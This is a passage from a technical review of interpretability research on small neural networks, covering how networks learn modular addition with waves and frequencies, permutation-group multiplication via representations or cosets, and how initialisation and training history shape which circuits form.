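This picture also suggests how many frequencies a network should learn. Suppose a network uses $m$ of them, picked at random and equally strong. The right answer then scores $m$, and the question is how likely it is to beat every wrong answer by more than $\delta m$, where $\delta$ is a fraction you choose. McCracken and colleagues estimate that the chance is at least $\rho$ if

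$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For $n = 59$, a success probability of 0.9 and $\delta = 0.1$, this is

$$\frac{8.16 + 3.22}{2.45} \approx 4.6$$

so five frequencies are enough, out of the 29 available. Multiplying the modulus by ten adds only about two more, because the bound grows with the logarithm of $n$.

McCracken and colleagues state the bound as a theorem, but in the appendix they call the calculation a heuristic. It replaces each cosine with an approximation that is good only near the peak, and a later simplification makes the answer larger. Without that simplification, the same estimate gives four frequencies a success rate of about 94%. They also say that nobody knows which values of $\rho$ and $\delta$ describe real networks. The bound gives the number of frequencies that is enough for a comfortable margin, but training doesn't have to find that many.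 Some of their networks solved the task with a single frequency, though rarely and with poor margins.

The number of frequencies that networks learned grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus, for moduli from single figures to several thousand, with one important exception. Networks with a single hidden layer that received the two numbers directly, without a trainable representation of them, learned all $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ frequencies for modulus $n$, as earlier theory had predicted. Adding either a trainable representation or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues do not know why. The minimal form of their algorithm specifies a logarithmic number of frequencies, so the exception means that the networks combine frequencies in the same way but don't all follow the same rule for how many to use.

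The link to the original theorem is also weaker than the shared logarithm suggests. The theorem splits a modulus into factors that have no common divisor greater than 1, so it can't split 64, which is a power of 2. The networks still used several frequencies for 64, as they did for other moduli.

### How well the simple neuron model fits

McCracken and colleagues tested the simple neuron model by replacing neurons with fitted waves and checking whether the network still answered every question correctly. They tested networks with one to four layers over a grid of learning rates and weight decay strengths, with ten seeds at each setting. A single failure among the ten counted against a setting, so this test is stricter than checking for a good statistical fit.

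The model fitted the first layer well in every architecture. In multilayer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of layers without attention, sums of these waves could also replace the neurons of later layers, and accuracy stayed at 100% over most of the grid. In transformers this worked only for the first layer. Later layers also contained waves in $a + b$, which no sum of separate waves in $a$ and $b$ can produce. So the networks computed the angle of the sum, as the Clock requires, but mostly after the first layer rather than in the attention step before it.

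The model fitted wide networks better than narrow ones, whose neurons often had a second, weaker frequency. About a quarter of the networks trained on addition modulo 91 also had neurons that mixed several related frequencies. Removing a group of these neurons from one network hardly affected its accuracy.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes a clearer departure, with perceptrons that learned input weights close to square waves, which jump between two values instead of varying smoothly. The strongest frequency in a square wave accounts for about 81% of its variation and higher frequencies account for the rest, so a smooth wave approximates such a neuron well but not exactly. The output phase still equaled the sum of the two input phases, as expected.

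### Discs and tori

The same research group then asked what shape the neurons form together. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, December 2025) compared four architectures, all trained on addition modulo 59. Two were perceptrons, one that received the sum of the two numbers' coordinates and one that received both sets of coordinates side by side. The other two were Zhong and colleagues' transformers, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention.

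Take all the neurons with one frequency and write $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ for the angles of the two inputs. If each neuron has the same phase $\phi$ for both inputs, its input is

$$(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b)\cos\phi - (\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)\sin\phi$$

Every neuron in the group then combines the same two quantities, twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, so the neurons' joint activity lies on a flat disc however many there are. If the two phases vary independently, the group keeps four quantities, the sine and cosine of each angle. Its activity then lies on a torus, the surface of a ring, where every pair of inputs has its own point.

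| Architecture | Typical shape in the first layer |
|---|---|
| Perceptron, inputs added | Disc |
| Transformer, constant attention | Disc |
| Transformer, ordinary attention | Disc |
| Perceptron, inputs side by side | Torus |

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined Model B, a transformer with ordinary attention, using the weights Zhong and colleagues had published. They found that two dimensions explained over 99% of the variation in a group of its neurons, which formed a disc rather than the circle expected from the Clock. They then compared phases across hundreds of trained networks. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the two kinds of transformer differed by about 0.02 to 0.03, and each differed from the side-by-side perceptron by about 0.17 to 0.21.

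Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also counted the holes in each layer's shape, using 100 seeds for each architecture and depth. A disc has no holes, a circle has one, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed space. In most networks, the first layer had the shape listed in the table above, and later layers moved towards a circle. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

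*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) later trained perceptrons with side-by-side inputs on addition modulo 31, using many different learning rules. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same wave-based computation, and none produced the Pizza. The side-by-side inputs help to explain this. Zhong and colleagues had already seen a hint of it in a side experiment, where one-layer networks with side-by-side inputs had much higher distance irrelevance than networks that added the inputs. The way the two numbers enter the network may therefore matter more than attention does.

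Sager and colleagues also found that the learning rule changed the circuit but not the algorithm. Under the standard rule, the computation was concentrated in the equivalent of about 154 of the first layer's 256 neurons, while a version that equalised the learning signal across neurons spread it over 254. Switching to this version after grokking spread out the existing circuit without reducing accuracy.

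### Does the shared template exclude anything?

On its own, the definition of an approximate coset excludes very little. McCracken and colleagues note in an appendix that every wave-shaped neuron satisfies their theorem. This is because any wave is positive on a run of neighbours around its peak. Square waves also satisfy the theorem. The definition doesn't limit the length of the run, so the run can cover the whole circle.

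A network that added $a$ and $b$ as ordinary integers and subtracted $p$ when the total was too large would need a neuron that switches on once $a + b$ reaches $p$. For any fixed $b$ above 1, that neuron would be active for an unbroken run of values of $a$, which is an approximate coset with a step of 1. If the template also admits this method, it doesn't distinguish between algorithms that most people would call different.

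The schoolchild's network would fail the requirement that neurons follow waves, and so would one that memorised the table with neurons that each respond to a single number. Real networks passed, keeping their accuracy when fitted waves replaced their neurons. The well-supported part of the unification is therefore that networks represent the numbers by waves, usually at a few frequencies, and add up the evidence from each. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) similarly describes two-layer networks as taking a majority vote among waves.

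McCracken and colleagues also chose their level of description after seeing results. They first expected networks to use exact cosets when the modulus was composite, but many frequencies did not correspond to an exact coset, so they widened the definition. This is normal research, and they report it openly, but a definition widened to fit the networks already examined needs to be tested on new networks that could contradict it.

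The unexplained two-thirds of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks would be a good place to look for another algorithm. McCracken and colleagues argue that the odd curves appear when a researcher plots a wave of one frequency against a wave of another, and they show this in a network of their own. That explains the curves, but probably not why the networks failed the filter, which checked each dimension separately and would have passed two clean waves of different frequencies. The networks that failed may have had dimensions that mixed frequencies, which can happen by accident when two circles are about the same size, or some may have used another algorithm. The published results do not show which explanation is right.

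The December study makes a narrower claim that is easier to refute, because it rules out the Clock's circle in the first layer, whereas the earlier template includes the Clock as one of its versions. The study's evidence against the Clock comes from the measured phases. Its theorem can't supply that evidence because it starts from the simple neuron model, which assumes that attention has not already multiplied the inputs. The study's broader suggestion, that every network learns the torus or a linear projection of it, is weaker because a linear projection can discard almost any information, including one of the two inputs.

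### What Clock and Pizza still predict differently

The two algorithms differ in what a network has computed just after attention. For example, 1 + 1 and 6 + 3 both equal 2 modulo 7. In the Clock, both pairs are at the same point by then, so swapping their internal states should not affect any later computation. In the Pizza, at frequency 1, the pairs' midpoints lie on opposite sides of the centre, at distances of 1 and 0.22, so the swap should change the margin by which the right answer outscores the others. Another test would be to fix a trained transformer's attention weights at their average. A network running the Pizza should lose little accuracy, while one running the Clock should fail.

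The existing measurements don't fully support either side. The disc inside Model B counts against a pure Clock. But a pure disc would carry very little information about nearly opposite pairs, and Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference between the inputs even when Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that a few neurons in transformers with ordinary attention already carried waves in $a + b$ in the first layer. They describe attention as a weak source of multiplication, which would put these networks between the two algorithms.

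Their own figures for the older measures also show a remaining difference. Gradient symmetricity separated the two kinds of transformer by 0.77, which they label a very strong difference, although individual networks overlapped. In the appendix, they conclude from these measures that neither transformer performs plain vector addition, but in the main text they assign the vector-addition disc to both. The two kinds of transformer also had different learning rates and weight decay, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled.

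On this evidence, the answer depends on how much detail the description of an algorithm includes, as it did for Sun and Toneva's sorting networks. If an algorithm is the sequence of intermediate quantities a network computes, a network that keeps only the midpoint runs a different algorithm from one that keeps both angles, because they lose different information. The network's design largely determines which algorithm it learns. With the design fixed, most seeds produce the same shape but different frequencies. If the description leaves out how the network combines the angles, nearly all the networks whose neurons researchers have fitted use the same method.

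Both answers describe where training ends up but don't explain why. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that even though waves can solve modular addition, it doesn't follow that gradient descent must find them.

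## Which details differ from run to run, and what selects them?

Networks that add using waves can differ in which frequencies they use. The three modular-addition transformers that Schiffman trained all learned to rotate, but at different sets of frequencies. *A short replication of Bilal Chughtai's paper "A Toy Model of Universality"*, a student project by mapreader4 (2024), likewise found that four networks trained on addition modulo 113 had few frequencies in common. The full addition table favours no frequency over another, so something particular to each run must select them.

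### Frequencies that start strong tend to survive

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, looked for that something in the starting weights. They trained perceptrons with two hidden layers on addition modulo a prime such as 59, for which there are 29 frequencies. These networks represent each number $n$ by a trainable vector $\mathbf{E}_n$, its embedding. The vectors start out random, so they contain a little of every frequency. Ding and colleagues measured how much with a Fourier transform, which gives frequency $k$ a signal of

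$$\left\|\sum_{n=0}^{p-1} e^{-2\pi i kn/p}\,\mathbf{E}_n\right\|^2$$

During training, most of the signals fell almost to zero, leaving only three to five frequencies. The networks needed about three to work. They failed when the researchers removed all but one frequency, still had a high loss with two, and reached a loss near zero with three.

To find out what the surviving frequencies had in common, Ding and colleagues trained a model 50 times from the same starting embedding, varying the other initial weights and the training examples. They repeated this for ten embeddings. A frequency's initial signal had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of runs in which that frequency survived. The signal therefore predicts the odds of survival well, but the same embedding could still lead to different surviving frequencies in different runs.

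A frequency's starting signal also has a causal effect on whether it survives. When Ding and colleagues raised one frequency's signal far above the average before training, that frequency survived nearly every time, and when they lowered it far below, it rarely did. In another test they planted two frequencies and nearly removed the rest. The stronger of the two always survived, but training sometimes revived a frequency that had started near zero, and they could not explain why.

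How much a signal shrinks early in training also matters. Weight decay shrank every signal in the first four steps, but the survivors tended to shrink less. A linear classifier that used both the initial signal and this early change labelled frequencies as surviving or dying with 83.8% accuracy. If four of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that all of them die is right 86% of the time, so 83.8% is impressive only if the test contained similar numbers of survivors and non-survivors.

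Ding and colleagues compare the frequencies to species competing for limited resources, and support this with their finding that larger embeddings ended up with more frequencies. But a simple linear equation fitted the signals' changes over time well, and in it some pairs of frequencies increased each other's growth while others reduced it.

### The widest margin needs every frequency

If competition leaves only a few frequencies, one might expect a few to be the best solution. For one kind of network, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proved the opposite. The network has one hidden layer, takes the two numbers directly without an embedding, and squares each neuron's input instead of applying a ReLU. Its scores for the $p$ answers are

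$$f(a,b) = \sum_i (u_{i,a} + v_{i,b})^2\, w_i$$

where $u_{i,a}$ and $v_{i,b}$ are neuron $i$'s weights for the two inputs and $w_i$ is its list of output weights. The question is which weights give the largest margin for a given total size. Morwani and colleagues measure size by adding up the cubes of the neurons' individual norms and taking the cube root. With at least $4(p-1)$ neurons and the whole addition table as training data, the largest possible margin at size 1 is

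$$\gamma^* = \sqrt{\frac{2}{27}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{p}\,(p-1)}$$

In every network that reaches it, each neuron follows a single frequency, and every frequency from 1 to $(p-1)/2$ has at least one neuron.

Each neuron has a single frequency because splitting its weights between frequencies would reduce its average contribution to the margin. That contribution is a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of three strengths, one for each of the neuron's lists of weights. The limit on the weights' size applies to the squares of those strengths, so a neuron that splits its weights equally between two frequencies divides each strength by $\sqrt2$ and each product by $2\sqrt2$. The two products add up to only 71% of what one frequency would give.

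The reason for using every frequency is different. A neuron's output grows as the cube of its weights, and so does its contribution to the cubed size, so dividing the work among frequencies costs nothing. It also leaves the average lead over the wrong answers unchanged, but it evens out the individual leads. With $p = 7$ and a total strength of 1, the leads over answers that are off by 1, 2 and 3 are as follows:

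| Strengths of frequencies 1, 2 and 3 | Off by 1 | Off by 2 | Off by 3 | Average | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.38 | 1.22 | 1.90 | 1.17 | 0.38 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.80 | 1.56 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 0.80 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 |

The margin is the correct answer's smallest lead over any wrong answer, so it is largest when all three frequencies are equally strong and every wrong answer gets the same score.

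Morwani and colleagues note that the network in their proof is a special case of one that Andrey Gromov constructed by hand earlier in 2023. They trained networks of this kind with a small penalty on the same measure of size. Gradient descent brought the margin close to the predicted maximum, and all the frequencies were present. In that setting the seed doesn't affect which frequencies appear, although it can still affect the phases of the individual neurons.

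### Why most trained networks stop at a few

The theorem describes the best possible network as the penalty approaches zero, and most experiments don't meet its conditions. For a modulus of 113, the proof needs 448 neurons, while the networks in mapreader4's replication had 128. Training can also slow down long before the margin reaches its maximum. Once three or four frequencies are enough for the network to assign high probability to the correct answer on every training example, the loss is close to zero and the gradient does little to strengthen the other frequencies.

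Width and early success don't fully explain how many frequencies a network uses, because McCracken and colleagues found that adding an embedding or a second hidden layer was enough to cut the number from all of them to a handful. They don't identify the cause, which may be how the weight decay penalty scales with depth. With one hidden layer of ReLU units and no embedding, a frequency's squared norm rises in proportion to its score, so spreading the score over many frequencies doesn't increase the penalty.

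An embedding adds another layer of weights to the product, so doubling the weights now multiplies the score by eight but the squared norm by only four. One frequency with a score of 8 therefore has a squared norm of 4 units, while eight frequencies with a score of 1 each have a total squared norm of 8 units. This would favour a few strong frequencies, unless the wider margin from using more of them outweighed the larger norm. This is only a scaling argument, and it assumes that different frequencies use separate weights.

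### Weight decay can bring the other frequencies back

Schiffman's transformers had embeddings too, and at first their behavior fit this argument. They learned addition modulo 53 and grokked after about 800 passes through the training data. At that point their algorithmic cores had about 15 dimensions. But Schiffman kept training them for 20,000 passes with weight decay still on, and the cores grew to about 50 dimensions. Each of the 26 frequencies takes up two dimensions, so a core of this size has room for nearly all of them.

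Much of the growth was redundancy. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, but the number Schiffman had to delete to reduce accuracy to chance rose sharply. To check that weight decay was responsible, Schiffman copied the networks soon after they had grokked and turned off weight decay in the copies, and their cores stayed compact. Both versions kept dropout, which randomly silences parts of a network during training, so dropout alone did not cause the growth.

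It seems odd that a penalty on large weights should make a solution more elaborate. Schiffman's explanation is that several weak frequencies can have a smaller total norm than one strong one. Let $\alpha_k$ be the strength of frequency $k$, and let

$$\psi_k = 1 - \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{p}\right)$$

be the lead that one unit of it gives the right answer over its neighbour. After grokking the loss is nearly flat, so weight decay dominates and training approximately solves

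$$\min_{\alpha \geq 0}\ \sum_k \alpha_k^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k \alpha_k\psi_k \geq \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the margin the network needs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum in the constraint is at most $\|\alpha\|\,\|\psi\|$, so

$$\|\alpha\|^2 \geq \frac{\delta^2}{\|\psi\|^2}$$

The two sides are equal only when the strengths $\alpha_k$ are proportional to the leads $\psi_k$. Every $\psi_k$ is positive, so the optimal solution uses every frequency.

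For $p = 7$ the three leads are 0.38, 1.22 and 1.90, and their squares add up to 5.25. With all three frequencies, a margin of 1 needs a squared norm of $1/5.25$, or 0.19, and the strengths are 0.07, 0.23 and 0.36. The best single frequency is the third, which needs a squared norm of $1/1.90^2$, or 0.28, for the same margin.

This calculation counts only the lead over the neighbouring answer, but a network must also beat all the other wrong answers. With the strengths above, the lead over answers that are off by 2 or 3 is only 0.67, and with frequency 3 alone the smallest lead is 0.20. If the lead over every wrong answer must be at least 1, the smallest possible squared norm is 0.245, with all three frequencies at equal strength, while a single frequency needs 7.05. This stricter requirement therefore favours spreading strength across frequencies much more strongly.

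The derivation depends on two assumptions about the weight decay penalty. Schiffman states the first, which is that the frequencies must occupy nearly orthogonal sets of weights. Otherwise their squared norms don't simply add up, and spreading reduces the penalty less. The second is that the penalty for a frequency rises with the square of its strength. That holds if strength is proportional to the weights, but in a network with several trainable layers the strength depends on a product of weights, and the penalty can rise more slowly than the strength. Weight decay could then favour concentration instead. The experiment with the copied networks is therefore better evidence for core growth than the derivation is.

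Schiffman also used the theory to predict that networks grok sooner when the modulus is larger, because more frequencies push towards the general solution. In runs with moduli from 31 to 101, the delay followed the predicted curve closely. A larger modulus also means more training examples, so Schiffman tested the effect of extra examples separately by keeping the modulus at 31 and either training on several copies of the table or giving each number several names. The delay differed from the value predicted for 31 by no more than about a third.

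These results make the differences between seeds look less permanent. Two networks that have just grokked may share few frequencies, but if both go on to use nearly all 26, their frequencies will largely match. A researcher who stopped training at grokking would then overstate how much the seed matters. But in Ding and colleagues' networks, which also had strong weight decay, the losing frequencies died away. The two studies differ in architecture and length of training, among other things, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

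### Permutations and matrices

Addition modulo $p$ is one example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. Another is $S_5$, the 120 permutations (rearrangements) of five objects. Combining two permutations means doing one after the other, and the order matters. A network trained on $S_5$ receives two permutations, $a$ and $b$, and has to identify their combination, the single permutation $ab$.

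Chughtai and colleagues explained such networks with representation theory. A representation assigns a matrix $R(g)$ to each element $g$ so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and each frequency gives a different representation. $S_5$ has seven basic representations, whose matrices have between one and six rows. In this account the network looks up $R(a)$ and $R(b)$, multiplies them, and gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

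$$\text{tr}\left(R(a)\,R(b)\,R(c^{-1})\right)$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the entries on the diagonal and $c^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes $c$.

The most familiar matrices for $S_5$ are five-by-five tables of zeros and ones that record which object goes to which place. The trace counts the objects that end up where they started. If $c$ is the right answer, applying $ab$ and then undoing $c$ returns all five objects to their starting places. If $c$ is wrong, at most three objects return, because a permutation can't move only one. The trace for the right answer is therefore higher by at least 2. One of the four-row representations has a trace equal to this count minus one.

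### The coset reading

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same architecture and task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different explanation. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one, such as the 24 permutations in $S_5$ that leave object 1 in place. Its cosets divide the whole group into sets of equal size. In this example, one coset contains the permutations that send object 1 to place 1, another contains those that send it to place 2, and so on. Stander and colleagues found that nearly every neuron took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

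Two permutations together move object 1 to place 5 if the first moves it to some place $x$ and the second moves whatever is in $x$ to place 5. One neuron helps detect this by adding two numbers. The first number is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 when the first permutation moves object 1 to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, respectively. The second is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 when the second permutation moves whatever is in place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 to place 5. The numbers add to zero exactly when the two places match.

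A ReLU neuron outputs zero both when there is a match and when its total is negative. A second neuron with the signs reversed distinguishes the two cases. There are 25 possible matches to check, one for each pair of object and place, and the results identify the permutation.

Stander and colleagues tested this account on 128 networks trained on $S_5$. Removing the neurons that did not fit any subgroup left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the networks. Reversing the sign of both numbers had no effect, as expected, because they still cancel. Reversing only one cut accuracy to zero. The strongest evidence came from replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, which gives zero only for a match. The average loss fell from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$, even though the networks had never trained with this function.

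Stander and colleagues object that most of the evidence for the representation account fits cosets equally well. The scores match the traces, but a network that counted the cosets shared by $ab$ and $c$ would produce the same pattern. In the example above, that count is the number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place, which equals the trace of the five-by-five matrix. They found no evidence that the weights stored whole matrices or that the hidden layer multiplied them, except in the simplest case, which records only whether a permutation is even or odd.

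Whether two runs count as the same also depends on how we interpret their circuits. For one subgroup with ten elements, Stander and colleagues found circuits that behaved identically but concentrated on one representation in some runs and on another in others. These runs would count as different under the representation account but the same under the coset account.

### How far the two readings can be reconciled

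For the subgroups that keep one object in place, the two accounts describe nearly the same quantities. The 25 coset questions ask for the 25 entries of the permutation's five-by-five matrix. The entry of the product that records whether object 1 reaches place 5 is

$$R(ab)_{5,1} = \sum_x R(a)_{5,x}\,R(b)_{x,1}$$

Here $b$ acts first. The sum is 1 if the two places match and 0 otherwise. The pair of neurons detects the same match, but by cancelling two numbers rather than by multiplying entries and adding the results. So the accounts differ on which operation the network uses to detect the match, and the interventions favour cancellation.

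Morwani and colleagues' theorem for groups does not distinguish between them. It shows that in the maximum-margin quadratic network, each neuron belongs to one representation and every representation except the trivial one appears. A neuron can belong to one representation whether or not its values are constant on cosets. The proof also requires 1,190 neurons for $S_5$, while the networks that Stander and colleagues analyzed had 128.

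*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) credits *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2025) with reconciling the two descriptions. McCracken and colleagues propose a broader unification, in which networks trained on any group use exact or approximate cosets. They tested this only on modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues' work for permutations, so their claim remains a conjecture for other groups.

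### A tie that every seed broke the same way

Jeong and colleagues also asked whether one can calculate which representation a network will learn. They reasoned that the embedding must contain one or more complete representations that together distinguish all the group's elements. For $S_5$, the smallest candidates are the two representations that use 4×4 matrices, each of which takes up 16 of the 120 available dimensions. Restricting the embedding to one of these 16-dimensional subspaces cut the median time to grok from 64,050 steps to 150, whereas networks restricted to a random subspace of the same size never even fitted the training data.

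The same candidate, the representation linked to the coset circuit, won with all 20 seeds, whichever had been stronger at the start. Their theory treats the two candidates as tied, which would suggest that each wins in about half the runs, as frequencies do in modular addition. The preference was slight. A random embedding has about 13% of its squared norm in each candidate. Raising the losing candidate's share to 15% changed the winner in three of ten runs, and raising it to 18% changed it in all ten.

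Jeong and colleagues do not know why training always favours the same representation, but the two representations are less interchangeable than two frequencies are. Relabelling the numbers turns one frequency into another, but no relabelling of $S_5$ turns one of these representations into the other. Although they have the same dimension, one may still be easier to learn. The coset circuit suggests how, since neurons that track where a permutation sends a single object need to distinguish only five values, and such neurons belong only to the favoured representation.

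This uniformity seems to conflict with Chughtai and colleagues' finding that representations vary by seed. The difference may partly be due to what each study measured. Chughtai and colleagues recorded every representation a network used, while Jeong and colleagues recorded only which of the two candidates won. In eight of the 20 runs, the winner accounted for only 33% to 58% of the embedding's squared norm at the end of training, so the rest of the embedding could still have differed between runs.

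## When do initialisation and training history decide which solution is learned?

A network's starting weights help determine which frequencies it uses for modular addition, but solutions with different frequencies are variants of the same algorithm. It is harder to tell whether the starting weights also determine which algorithm a network learns, because a network can contain parts of several at once. Even when all of its answers come from one algorithm, another may already be forming.

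### Basins and algorithms

The forum post *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* points out that when Nanda and colleagues studied modular addition, they found that the circuits for the general algorithm started to form almost as soon as training began. The gradient pointed mostly towards memorising but also slightly towards the general algorithm, so training improved both. Test performance changed noticeably only when the general circuit was almost finished. The post uses this finding to object to a common picture of grokking, in which a network first finds a memorising solution, then drifts along the floor of that solution's basin until it happens to reach a path to the general one.

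As a toy example, suppose a memorising circuit adds $m$ to the score of the right answer, and a general circuit adds $abc$, the product of three parts that all have to work. If all four numbers start at 0.1, the general circuit adds 0.001. A small increase in $m$ raises the score 100 times as much as the same increase in $a$, because the effect of $a$ is multiplied by $bc = 0.01$. The general circuit therefore grows slowly at first. It grows faster as its parts get larger, and when they reach 0.5, the effect of each has risen to 0.25. For most of this time, the network would appear to be memorising if judged only by its outputs.

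The post concludes that the visible basin shows which algorithm currently dominates the outputs, but not where training is heading. It leaves open how far this conclusion generalises, because networks that grok have far more weights than their data require, and it says large language models do not.

One commenter replied that the network passes through dozens of basins between fitting the data and grokking, rather than staying in a single memorising basin, because each new piece of circuitry changes the algorithm. On this view, all the points in a basin have the same intermediate quantities and differ only by symmetries, and every mixture of memorising and generalising is a basin of its own.

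The post and the reply agree on most of what happens to the weights, and much of their disagreement is about the word "basin". The commenter defines a basin so that each one matches one algorithm, but then knowing the basin doesn't tell you where training will go next. If a basin is a region from which training descends to the same solutions, a network that still memorises is already in the general solution's basin, provided further training will take it there. Knowing this kind of basin tells you the final algorithm but not the current one. Under either definition, a network's behaviour halfway through training is a poor guide to the algorithm it will end with.

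Other commenters brought up mode connectivity, which is whether a path of low loss joins two trained networks, and distinguished straight paths from curved ones. According to one of them, *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* found curved paths between networks that used different mechanisms but no straight ones, even after reordering the neurons. A general proof that curved low-loss paths exist seems to need a layer with two neurons for every training example, or 100,000 neurons for 50,000 images. A straight path is therefore some evidence that two networks work alike, and a curved path is much weaker evidence.

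### Circuits that compete for the gradient

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition between a circuit that is quick to learn and one that is slow. The transformers receive a list of pairs followed by a single token, such as "ab, gh, ab, g", and have to supply the missing partner, h. A network can do this by memorising that g usually goes with h (in-weights learning) or by finding what followed g earlier in the sequence (in-context learning). An induction head performs in-context learning with two attention heads. The first marks each position with the token that came before it. The second finds the position marked with the current token and copies the token at that position.

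Musat and colleagues use the symmetries of the task to follow this competition without tracking every weight. Consistently swapping the tokens' names leaves the task unchanged, so the average gradient cannot favour any particular token. The gaps between the pairs are random, so it cannot favour any particular position either. In a transformer with two layers and one attention head in each, the weight changes that satisfy both conditions span only 28 dimensions: 4 for the first layer, 16 for the second and 8 for the output. If the weights start in this space, the average gradient also lies in it, so the weights stay in it throughout training. Such a space is called an invariant manifold.

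An invariant manifold need not be an attractor. For example, with the loss $x^2 - y^2$ for two weights, the line $y = 0$ is invariant because the gradient with respect to $y$ is zero there, so $y$ stays at zero. But any deviation from the line grows, because the loss falls on both sides of it. With the loss $x^2 + y^2$, the line is still invariant, but deviations shrink. Musat and colleagues prove that their manifold is invariant, but they have only observed attraction in experiments, where the weights moved towards the manifold during training. Ordinary random weights do not start on the manifold, so applying the theory to ordinary training depends on this observation. The proof also assumes that training uses the average gradient over all possible data, that the tokens' representations are perpendicular to one another, and that the matrices that determine what each head writes are fixed.

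In the two-layer transformer, learning concentrated on four of the 28 directions. Three of them make up the induction head. One attends to the previous token, one matches it with the current token, and one reads out the token found. The fourth outputs the memorised partner. It grew first, as the toy calculation would suggest, because it works alone while the induction head needs all three parts. When Musat and colleagues confined training to these four directions, learning proceeded much as it did in the full network.

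Once the network has memorised the usual partners, it has less to gain from an induction head. Let $f_r$ be the fraction of queries with rare tokens, which never recur from one sequence to another and so cannot be memorised. Let $f_v$ be the fraction of the remaining queries in which the sequence pairs a token with something other than its usual partner. Memorisation answers everything else, and a query that the network already answers confidently produces almost no gradient. The in-context circuit therefore receives only this fraction of the gradient it would have had without a memorising rival:

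$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v$$

With 10% rare tokens and 20% changed associations, the fraction is

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$$

Memorisation answers the other 72% of queries. If the gradient were 28% as large throughout training, plain gradient descent would need about 3.6 times as many steps to produce the same growth. If no associations changed, the fraction of queries that memorisation can't answer would fall to 10%. If there were also no rare tokens, that fraction would be zero, and training would not favour forming the induction head.

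The formula is accurate when the vocabulary is large and the memorised associations are strong. If the relevant pair appears twice in a sequence instead of once, the in-context gradient roughly doubles, as long as unrelated pairs greatly outnumber it.

In this task the early circuit delays the later one but does not block it, because memorisation can never work for queries with rare tokens.

### Three induction heads for one task

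Musat and colleagues also studied a case where no competing circuit has such a head start. In a three-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, an induction head can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. All three circuits solve the task in the same way. To see which would form, the researchers varied two initial weights. One belongs to the circuit in layers 1 and 2, and sets how strongly layer 2 matches what layer 1 wrote. The other is the equivalent weight in the circuit in layers 2 and 3.

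The obvious guess is that a circuit wins if its own weights start large. This was true only of the circuit in layers 2 and 3:

| Winning circuit | Initial weights that favoured it |
|---|---|
| Layers 2 and 3 | A large weight of its own |
| Layers 1 and 3 | A larger weight from the circuit in layers 1 and 2 |
| Layers 1 and 2 | A large weight of its own and a large one from the circuit in layers 2 and 3 |

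Musat and colleagues suggest an explanation. The two circuits that start in layer 1 share its attention head, so each helps the other form. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 requires those layers to do different jobs and competes with both. A large initial weight in that circuit may therefore hold back the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which lets the one in layers 1 and 2 form. Training curves from 12 seeds appear to support this explanation.

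The explanation also fits the boundaries on their map of outcomes. The boundary between the circuit in layers 2 and 3 and each of its competitors was very sharp, so a slight change in one initial weight could decide which circuit won. There was no such sharp boundary between the two cooperating circuits.

All three circuits carry out the same steps, so this is evidence against strong but not weak universality. The map covers only two weights of a simplified network. In an ordinary transformer, every weight varies from seed to seed, and nobody has shown that the outcomes divide as cleanly.

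### Disturbing a network early and late

In copy-and-disturb experiments, Kwok and colleagues found similar sensitivity in ResNet-20, a standard image network, trained to classify small photographs. At the start of training, a disturbance only 0.01% as large as the initial weights produced a high loss barrier between the two copies. The same disturbances had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only disturbances about 10% as large as the initial weights produced any barrier.

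Reordered neurons probably do not explain the barriers between the two copies. Realigning the neurons did not lower the barriers, although the same technique partly works for networks that start from unrelated weights. Pairs with higher barriers also had less similar internal activity, and averaging the outputs of less similar pairs improved accuracy more, as would happen if the two networks made different mistakes. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that a better alignment method might still find a match, but they think the copies learned different functions.

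Two networks that go through the same kinds of steps could still make different mistakes if their features differed somewhat. The experiment therefore does not show whether chance events early in training determine which algorithm a network learns.

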